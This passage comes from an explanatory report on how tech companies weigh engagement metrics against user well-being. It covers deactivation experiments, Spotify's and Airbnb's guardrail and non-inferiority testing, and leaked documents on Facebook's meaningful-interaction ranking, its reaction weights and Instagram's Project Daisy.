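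One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override them. The feature was optional, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept doing so until the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three more weeks of access to the limits. Someone whose behaviour always matched their considered wishes would have no reason to pay for a tool that restricts it.

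To test for habit, the researchers used a second random assignment, paying one group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. They still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. Using an app today therefore makes people use it more later, so a lapse of self-control affects later days too.

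Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the direct effect of the limits because the model accounts for how habits build up over time. Unlike the reflective self in Kleinberg's model, participants also underestimated their future use by about 4%, even just after being reminded how much they had used the apps recently.

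Individuals differ widely from this average. In a later policy paper with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that cut everyone's use by a third would serve many of its users badly.

Excess use also doesn't mean the service makes people worse off overall. The 2026 paper puts the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. On those figures, overuse wastes only part of the value. But the benefit estimates depend on what people say they would need to be paid to give up a platform, and deactivation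 experiments give some reason to doubt those answers.

### Paying people to stop

In a deactivation study, researchers pay a random group of people to deactivate their accounts and then compare their well-being with that of a control group. This method measures the effect of a whole product, including harm that users do not attribute to it.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Participants who deactivated it spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, knew less about the news, and held less polarised political views. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and wanted less money to give it up. When surveys ask what people would accept to give up a service,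 as the one behind Facebook's ad-free holdout did, people may therefore ask for a high price partly because they have forgotten what life is like without it.

Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, published as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Because both groups deactivated for the first week, comparing them measures the effect of five extra weeks. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

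Some people in the deactivation group logged back in, so 15% to 20% of the group used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers scaled up the difference in outcomes between the groups to estimate the effect of staying off completely.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Reduction in use | Improvement in well-being index (standard deviations) |
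|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | None for four weeks | 0.09 |
| Payment for less use, 2020 | 1,933 in the whole study | 39% less for three weeks | 0.09 |
| Time limits, 2020 | 1,933 in the whole study | 16% less | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | None for five extra weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | None for five extra weeks | 0.041 |

The indices differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In the study of payments and time limits, for example, the gains came mostly from better concentration, and the effects on happiness, depression and anxiety were not significant. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance after they corrected for the study's 61 outcomes, most of which were political.

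### Are these effects large?

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical Facebook user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so giving up Facebook had about 22% of that effect and giving up Instagram about 15%. That isn't trivial for something that is free and affects billions of people, but it is far less than we would expect if the platforms ruined most users' lives.

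These experiments could miss serious harms from social media. Five weeks may be too short to detect them, and no one under 18 took part. Participants also replaced about three-quarters of the time they had spent on Facebook, and all the time they had spent on Instagram, with other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with apps like TikTok and YouTube, and would show no effect if those were equally bad for people. Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, giving up Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, nearly three times the average, though Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

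The true effects may also be smaller than estimated. Participants knew they had stopped using the platform, and many had probably heard that this is good for them. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week may have been the ones benefiting least from it. The researchers adjusted for differences they could observe, such as political views, but not for how much people benefited from Facebook.

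Both sides can agree that the earlier evidence was weak. The researchers found seven previous experiments that lasted at least a week. These had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, but their confidence intervals were on average 0.28 wide, more than four times the Facebook effect. Comparing heavy and light users was also unreliable, as at Pandora, and sometimes gave results with the wrong sign.

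Because these effects are so small, companies also can't use well-being surveys to judge everyday changes. If a new ranking removed a tenth of the harm that Facebook does, which would be remarkable for one change, it would improve well-being by 0.006 standard deviations. By the usual formula, detecting this takes 16/0.006², or about 440,000 completed surveys in each group. The largest deactivation experiment ever run had about 31,000 in total, across two platforms. Companies can realistically use well-being surveys to assess a whole product or a major redesign, but routine tests require more sensitive proxies, such as ratings of individual posts.

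### Products that users wish did not exist

Deactivation studies usually remove one person from a network that everyone else still uses. That person loses touch with friends and misses shared jokes, which makes leaving seem less beneficial. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the value of a platform from the disadvantage of being the only one without it.

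Suppose a student would want $50 to leave TikTok for a month while her classmates stayed on it, but would pay $20 for everyone, herself included, to leave. The standard way of measuring welfare uses only the first answer, which puts TikTok's value to her at $50. But part of the $50 is compensation for being left out, a harm that exists only because the others use TikTok. The second answer suggests that she would be $20 better off if TikTok didn't exist.

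Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments with real payments to measure how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, both platforms made students better off. After the researchers accounted for the harm to people who don't use a platform when others do, the average value of each platform was negative. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a summary of the study published by Tech and Social Cohesion, puts the share of users who are worse off at 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram.

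The results apply to students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do. The second question is also harder to answer accurately than the first. People know roughly what a month without TikTok would be like, but few have lived through a month in which nobody around them had it. They may imagine that everyone would go outdoors, when most would open another app.

Still, the finding points to something nearly every method a company might use would miss. A/B tests and holdouts leave the network in place, so they can't measure how users would fare without it. Retention is even worse, because more people stay when being left out is more painful. If the students' answers are right, a platform could have loyal users who rate its posts highly and would have to be paid well to leave, but who would all be happier if it closed.

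### Project Mercury

Meta began its own deactivation study, which became public through a lawsuit by American school districts against several social media companies. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked on the study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. Internal documents the plaintiffs obtained state that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings.

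Not everyone at Meta accepted that explanation. Firstpost quotes an employee's message from the filing: "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison." LegalReader reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the company of lying to Congress about what it knew.

Meta said publicly that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. Meta said the pilot had failed to overcome expectation effects. People who already believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after a week away simply because they expect to.

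This is a problem for all deactivation research, since there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. Results from short studies also vary widely. Two of the earlier experiments that the 2025 paper reviews lasted a week and had about 150 people or fewer each. They found improvements of 0.02 and 0.47 standard deviations, and a one-week pilot could have come out almost anywhere in that range. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which passages to include in the court filing.

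However, the objection is a better reason to improve a study than to abandon the question. The election experiment, which Meta's researchers helped to run in the autumn of 2020, reduced the problem by having the control group deactivate for a week too. This didn't remove the problem entirely, because people who stay away for six weeks may expect more benefit than people who stay away for one. But its results were in the same direction as Mercury's. The academics in that partnership had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta had agreed in advance that it could not block publication. With Mercury, Meta alone could decide whether to follow an unwelcome result with a better experiment or stop the research.

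## Setting guardrail metrics and deciding whether to launch

Well-being surveys need too many respondents for routine A/B tests, so companies mainly use guardrail metrics, drawn from data they already log, to look for the side effects of everyday changes. Before a test starts, they have to decide how large a loss they will accept and what to do if one metric improves while another declines.

### Spotify's launch rule

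Spotify has a standard rule for these decisions. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) divides the metrics in an experiment into four kinds. Its example is a change meant to get people to play more music.

| Kind of metric | What the team wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Has it improved? | Minutes of music played |
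| Guardrail | Can we rule out a loss larger than the margin? | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | Has it got significantly worse? | Share of users whose app crashes |
| Quality | Did the experiment itself work? | Whether the groups have the planned sizes |

Podcast minutes are a guardrail because people might play more music simply by giving up podcasts. Every success and guardrail metric also counts as a deterioration metric. Spotify's software recommends launching a change if and only if:

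- at least one success metric is significantly better;
- every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test;
- no success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse;
- no quality test finds a fault in the experiment.

Unlike a weighted overall evaluation criterion, this rule doesn't let a large gain in music make up for a failed guardrail. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that a company with several lines of business may be unable to agree on one combined score, and that its employees may struggle to understand why the score changed.

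### Why finding no significant harm is not enough

When a test finds no statistically significant fall in a guardrail metric, the change may still have done harm that the test missed. Nettiksimmons (2019), in *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, a post for the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, compares launching on such a result to looking for a backpack in 80% of a room and concluding that it isn't there. A test with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of the size it was designed to detect. Smaller tests miss more, so a team that launches whenever it finds no significant fall will pass almost every change if it collects very little data.

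Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, distinguishes having no evidence of harm from having evidence of no harm. A non-inferiority test demands the second. The team fixes a margin Δ, the largest loss it will accept, and assumes that the change is at least that bad until the data rule it out. If δ is the treatment effect, the two hypotheses are

H₀: δ ≤ −Δ

H₁: δ > −Δ

In practice, a change passes if the whole 95% interval for its effect lies above −Δ.

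Suppose a streaming service keeps 60% of its users from one month to the next and sets a retention margin of −0.5% of that level, or −0.3 percentage points. It tests the same change on two different scales and happens to get the same estimate both times.

| Users per group | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Significant fall? | Passes with a margin of −0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 569,000 | −0.1% | −0.4% to +0.2% | No | Yes |
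| 80,000 | −0.1% | −0.9% to +0.7% | No | No |

A team that looked only for significant harm would launch after either test. But the smaller test can't rule out a loss of 0.9%, so the change fails the guardrail. This isn't evidence that the change is harmful, and the team may only need to test it on more users.

In a very large test, the estimate might be −0.3% with an interval from −0.4% to −0.2%. The test then shows that retention fell, but by less than the margin. European guidance on drug trials, which Nettiksimmons quotes, accepts such a result as proof of non-inferiority and adds that if the result is unacceptable, the margin was wrong. Spotify's full rule would block the launch, because the guardrail is also a deterioration metric. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* describes a more lenient rule, under which a change can pass its guardrail even if the decline is significant.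 The two rules give different results only when the interval is narrower than the margin, which takes an unusually large test.

A bug that shows the old version to some of the treatment group makes the two groups more alike, so a non-inferiority test becomes more likely to accept a bad change. In an ordinary test for improvement, the same bug makes a good change harder to detect, and the usual mistake is to reject it. If a change lowers retention by 0.6% but a quarter of the treatment group never sees it, the measured loss will be about 0.45%, which is inside the margin. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, a medical paper, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10% if one participant in ten switches to the other treatment. Spotify's quality tests are therefore especially important for guardrails, although a check on the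 sizes of the groups won't detect that some people saw the wrong version.

### More guardrails require more users

Companies that test many metrics usually tighten the threshold for significance, because every metric is another chance to find an improvement that isn't real. With five independent success metrics and a 5% threshold, a change that does nothing has a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of success metrics, to 1% each, lowers that chance to about 5%.

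Guardrails don't need that correction, because a change has to pass all of them to launch. A change that lowers retention by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the retention test, and also requiring it to pass a test on podcast minutes can't raise its chance of launching.

The cost of extra guardrails falls on good changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing all five is

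0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

With ten guardrails, it is 11%. The same arithmetic applies whenever a launch depends on passing several tests, including the behaviour tests that AI developers run before releasing a model.

Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by giving each test more power. Let β be the chance of rejecting a good change that the company will tolerate overall, and G the number of guardrails. The power of each test should be

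1 − β / (G + 1)

The extra 1 is for the requirement that a success metric improve. With β = 0.2 and five guardrails, each test needs 96.7% power. A good change then fails each of the six requirements at most 3.3% of the time, so it fails one or more of them at most 20% of the time, however the metrics are related. Raising power from 80% to 96.7% takes about 1.8 times as many users.

Deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change through a false alarm. If α₋ is the total chance of such an alarm, the required power becomes

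1 − (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

or 97.4% in the example if α₋ is 5%. (The paper's formal statement of this result prints α for α₋, but the proof has the right version.) In simulations with five independent guardrails, a good change passed all of them 33% of the time without any correction and 87% of the time with it. Its chance of satisfying the whole launch rule rose from 26% to 86%.

Every guardrail therefore adds to the sample an experiment needs, which gives teams a reason to leave some out. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters often hesitate to include a metric that needs a large sample. If they leave it out but still consider it when deciding whether to launch, they no longer know their risk of a wrong decision. Spotify makes some guardrails compulsory. Every experiment must monitor global metrics such as app stability, along with others chosen for the part of the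 app it changes (Rydberg, 2026, *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*). Microsoft's experimentation team also recommends a core set of metrics for all of a product's experiments.

Deterioration metrics take less work, since nobody has to choose a margin or collect enough data to prove that the change is safe. Schultzberg and colleagues concede that this is a compromise. Such a test should catch a large regression, but passing it is only weak evidence that the change does no harm.

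### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine how much retention is worth giving up for better recommendations. Spotify's advice is to consider how important the guardrail is compared with the success metric, and to express the margin in units that relate to what users experience, such as 50 milliseconds of extra start-up time. The margin also has to be large enough to test. Using the usual formula with the margin as the effect to detect, the streaming service in the example needs

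16 × 0.24 / 0.003² ≈ 427,000 users per group

for a margin of 0.5%. A margin of 0.1% would take nearly 11 million.

Those figures assume that the change is harmless. If it worsens the metric by 0.25%, its true effect is half as far from the margin, and showing that it is within the margin takes four times as many users. Nettiksimmons gets this backwards because her formula has a sign reversed. In her example, a test of a satisfaction score with a margin of 0.1 points needs 2,103 people per group if the two versions are equally good. She calculates that 1,737 would be enough if the new version were 0.01 points worse, but the correct figure is about 2,600.

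She is right that the margin also should not be larger than the gain the current version brought when the company introduced it, a limit that comes from medicine. Suppose the service's present recommendation system raised retention by 0.4% over the one before. With a margin of 0.5%, the company could replace it with something worse than that earlier system. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, drug regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the established drug's benefit. They also want the margin to be no wider than the smallest difference that matters clinically, and they apply whichever limit is narrower. Preserving half of the 0.4% gain would mean a margin of 0.2%, which would require about 2.7 million users per group.

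The same paper points out that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of huge trials. A product team has the same incentive, and also wants its feature to launch. Spotify therefore lets a company set the margins for a whole area of its product, so that teams can't adjust them after seeing their results. Schultzberg thinks the main benefit of non-inferiority testing is that teams have to discuss openly which trade-offs they would accept. Teams new to experiments usually begin by looking only for significant harm, because they don't yet know how much their metrics normally vary. Almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year.

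### How permitted losses add up

Spotify's *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins* gives a training example in which purchases per visitor change by an estimated −0.2%, with an interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. The change passes because the whole interval is above the margin of −1%. The best estimate is still a loss of 0.2%, and Rydberg warns that losses of this size can accumulate when nobody is watching the metric.

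Spotify runs enough experiments for this to matter. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that teams ran 520 of them in one year on the mobile home screen alone. In the divisions that do most of the company's testing, about 12% of experiments find an improvement with no sign of regression. If 12% of the home-screen tests led to launches, there would have been about 62. If each one lowered the same guardrail metric by 0.2%, the total loss would be

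1 − 0.998⁶² ≈ 11.7%

although every launch was well within a margin of 1%. The true total would probably be much smaller, because some launches would raise the metric. But *Beyond Winning* also explains that in a mature product the effects of changes lean towards the negative, since a single bug is enough to make things worse. A company therefore can't count on gains and losses cancelling out.

Giving the tests more power doesn't prevent this, because the extra power that lets more harmless changes pass also lets more small losses pass. With a margin of 0.5%, a change that really worsens the metric by 0.25% passes about 29% of the time in a test designed for 80% power, and about 47% of the time in one designed for 96.7%.

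Medical researchers call this "biocreep". *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments, each adopted after a trial finds it non-inferior to the one before. The fourth is 40% less effective than the original standard of care. As a remedy, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins for migraine drugs partly on the original trials against a placebo, rather than only on the latest comparison between two drugs.

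A company could try to solve the problem by tightening its margins. To keep the total loss from 50 launches below 1%, it would need a margin of about 0.02% for each launch. At that margin, the streaming service would need 267 million users per group in every test. Measuring the total directly with a global holdout is far easier.

The number of launches is also growing. Rydberg gives the example of a team that used to ship 10 features a quarter and now ships 40 with AI coding tools. If its margins stay the same, the team can lose four times as much in a quarter without failing a test.

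Guardrails stop some bad launches, but it is hard to tell how many. Rydberg writes that Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* says the figure includes experiments in which the success metric simply didn't improve, so guardrails must have stopped a smaller share.

### Airbnb's reviews

Airbnb uses guardrails to decide which experiments people need to discuss. The aim is to catch cases in which one team improves its own metric at another team's expense. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a summary of an account by the company's data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three checks:

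- Impact: the estimated fall in a metric must be smaller than a threshold t.
- Power: the standard error must be smaller than a set fraction of t, such as 0.8t, so a team can't pass by running a tiny test.
- Significant negative: for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant fall fails, however small.

If t is 0.5%, the power check allows a standard error of up to 0.4%. A non-inferiority test with the same margin and 80% power would need about five times as many users. But the smaller sample gives weaker evidence. A change that truly worsens the metric by 0.5% has a 50% chance of passing the impact check, compared with 2.5% in a non-inferiority test. At the largest permitted standard error, a harmless change would fail the impact check about 11% of the time.

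These error rates would be poor for an automatic rule, but at Airbnb a failed check leads to a review by the affected teams. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and the company stops about five. Perhaps most of the other 20 were false alarms or had benefits that justified the loss, or perhaps reviewers are reluctant to stop a feature that colleagues have already built. We can't tell which from the totals alone.

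Airbnb can also raise t for experiments that cover a smaller share of its users, so that they don't have to run much longer than the others. Doubling t lets a test pass the power check with a quarter as many users. A higher t makes sense for a feature that few people will ever see, because the total damage is limited, but it would be a mistake for one that the company tests on a few people and then gives to everyone.

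Airbnb automatically stops experiments that are clearly doing serious damage. In *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe software that gradually exposes more users to a change and monitors its metrics for the first 24 hours. If a metric falls by more than 20%, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less, the software shuts the experiment down.

Spotify also leaves room for judgement. When a guardrail fails, Rydberg recommends that the team investigate whether the loss is lasting and whether the metric reflects value to users. He also warns that teams who wait for the results before deciding what counts as a regression will explain every one away. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice, because a team that wants to launch can nearly always find reasons to doubt the metric. Airbnb's reviews reduce the problem by involving the teams whose metrics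 would get worse. But if no team is responsible for a metric, such as how many users regret the time they spent, nobody at the review has a reason to defend it.

### When guardrails protect the company

In 2020, concern about traffic led Facebook to limit a change intended to reduce harm. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report, describes experiments that the company's engineers called "P(Bad for the World)". The team asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down in the news feed.

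The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than with the first version, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved the second version.

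In Spotify's terms, the success metric was exposure to posts that users considered bad for the world, and the guardrail was sessions. Facebook had a change that reduced this exposure, but chose a weaker one that didn't reduce sessions. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, replied that Facebook never makes a news feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, but a guardrail can determine the decision even when the company considers other factors.

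The fall in sessions could have been a sign of harm to users. Bing treats visits as evidence of satisfaction, and some people may enjoy posts that they think are bad for the world. But sessions are a poor guide here, because much of the harm from such a post may fall on people other than its reader, and the reader's visits don't measure that harm. The fall might also have been temporary, like the drop in watch time when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Roose and colleagues don't report how many sessions Facebook lost or how long the tests ran.

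Several lawsuits allege that companies have applied such limits to safety features. State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) accuses TikTok of strictly limiting any change that could reduce the time people spend on the app, including safety changes. Carrier Management (2025) reports plaintiffs' claim that Meta blocked tests of safety features for young people because it feared they would hurt growth. According to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" of its daily time limit for teenagers, a feature meant to reduce their use, if that use fell by more than 10%. Average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. These are plaintiffs' accounts, based on documents they selected.

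A company could use the same statistics to protect users by reversing the roles of the two metrics. Facebook's model could score the posts shown in any experiment, so the company could have launched changes aimed at growth only if the experiment showed that they didn't increase exposure to "bad for the world" posts by more than, say, 1%. It would have had to reject some changes that raised sessions. It would also have had to keep surveying users to check the model, since a ranking that favoured posts the model wrongly scored as harmless would also pass.

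## Cases in which engagement and user welfare came apart

Companies rarely publish decisions like Facebook's choice of a weaker "bad for the world" ranking, so most of what outsiders know about conflicts between engagement and welfare comes from leaks and lawsuits. For a few products, the documents are detailed enough to trace a decision from the metric to the launch.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

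In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that would get friends and relatives talking. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* and warned publishers that fewer people might see their articles and videos. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

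Facebook had already accepted one such loss. It told investors that changes it made in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users (Facebook, 2018).

Facebook also had a business reason for the new ranking. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Their evidence came from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, also disclosed to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

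Facebook called its new metric meaningful social interactions, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same documents, lists the metric's point values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five "tokens" (roughly, words). It could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

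Suppose a friend's holiday photo gets 100 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 5 significant comments, all from friends whose interactions count in full. It earns 100 + 50 + 150 = 300 points. A link to a divisive article gets 20 likes, 40 "angry" reactions and 30 significant comments. The formula scored a five-word insult the same as a five-word message of sympathy, so the article earns 20 + 200 + 900 = 1,120 points. Even if all of these interactions came from strangers, the article would still outscore the photo, with 336 points.

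The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used past experiments to estimate how many more posts people wrote after receiving extra likes or comments. These estimates measured what keeps people posting, which Facebook wanted for its own reasons and may not be what people find meaningful. The weights also didn't match some of the survey answers. Many people cared little about having their posts reshared, but a reshare counted at least five times as much as a like.

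The change mostly worked by the company's own metrics, slowing the decline in comments and generally increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but Metz cites an internal note from 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, but neither report gives figures.

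In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook's data scientists that the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and then found the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers. Another internal report, from April 2019, described complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

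Publishers and political parties had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns negatively would rather blame someone else for it. Still, their accounts fit the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which other people learn what a metric rewards. Facebook tried the new ranking at three strengths on some of its users before launch, but these tests might have missed the problem. Publishers had little reason to change what they wrote while most of their readers still saw the old ranking, so the tests could measure how people responded to existing posts but not how publishers would respond to the new ranking.

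Facebook's data scientists eventually focused on one part of the formula, "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending it to other topics. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI partly for people's well-being, and two years later it was protecting the metric from a change meant to reduce harm.

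In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that any algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content, and that for sensitive topics such as politics the company now thought the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which were older than Facebook. Stone is right about that, but the data scientists had claimed only that the ranking rewarded angry and misleading posts.

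### The weight on the angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each of its five new emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes, on the theory that an emoji showed stronger feeling than a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, describes how the company changed its mind. An employee had warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

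In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction to that of four likes. In July 2019 employees proposed cutting several reactions, including "angry", to one like or nothing, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020 it reduced every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

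Facebook could apparently have made this improvement a year earlier without losing engagement, but the documents don't show that it delayed for fear of such a loss. One employee wrote that "the voice of caution" had won because the company preferred not to treat emotions differently. Public relations also influenced the final weight. Metz quotes a proposal from July 2020 whose author had asked the communications staff whether a weight of zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend.

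Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for concentrating on anger when all five reactions had the same weight. The Post's own figures support this objection. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At four points per reaction, "angry" supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. It had much more influence on some posts, because angry clicks were concentrated on them. But the 30 points for a comment may well have done more to reward arguments than the emoji did.

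The scoring system also weakened Facebook's other protections. Facebook could halve a post's score when its software judged the post to be harmful. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. One employee commented, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Bing had capped revenue per user to prevent this kind of distortion.

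### Project Daisy

In Project Daisy, Instagram, which Facebook owns, considered hiding the number of likes on other people's posts while still letting people see the likes on their own. The company wanted to make teenagers less anxious about how their posts compared with others', and also hoped to improve its reputation. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper based on Haugen's documents, follows the project from its first tests to launch.

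For six weeks from November 14, 2019, Instagram gave the new version to 12% of its monthly users.

| Metric, all users | Effect of hiding like counts |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9%) |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% (±0.30%) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19%) |
| Daily users | −0.09% (±0.07%) |
| Time spent | −0.29% (±0.24%) |
| Comments | −2.1% (±0.7%) |

People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer. The true revenue loss could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Teenagers' daily use and time spent did not change significantly, but they wrote 2.7% fewer comments.

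The researchers also surveyed about 2,700 teenagers with visible like counts and 2,800 without them. These were the average answers in the seventh week, with higher numbers meaning more of what the question asked about.

| Question to teenagers | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How meaningful was the time you spent? | 3.21 | 3.16 |
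| How much did you care about the likes you received? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with others'? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

The case study lists effect sizes only for the last four questions, presumably because the differences on the first two were not significant. Each of the four effects is about 0.14 standard deviations. Teenagers compared likes less often, as one would expect when they could no longer see most like counts, but they did not feel better when looking at Instagram. A separate survey found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2%.

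However, the survey was too small to settle whether Daisy improved well-being. With about 2,750 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.076 standard deviations (by the usual formula, 4/√2,750). In the deactivation experiment of 2020, giving up Instagram altogether for five more weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.041 standard deviations. The survey would therefore probably have missed the benefit of removing the whole app, let alone one number in it.

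Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended a launch but admitted that their findings didn't strongly support it, so "the case for shipping" was "a judgment call". One argument in favour was that policymakers, journalists and academics were enthusiastic. The researchers advised against launching on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes and teenagers made up only about 5% of users. Facebook's test in Australia had also reduced the points people generated for meaningful social interactions, by 1.7% for reactions and 0.8% for comments. These points would fall whenever people reacted to fewer posts, even if the missing reactions had meant nothing.

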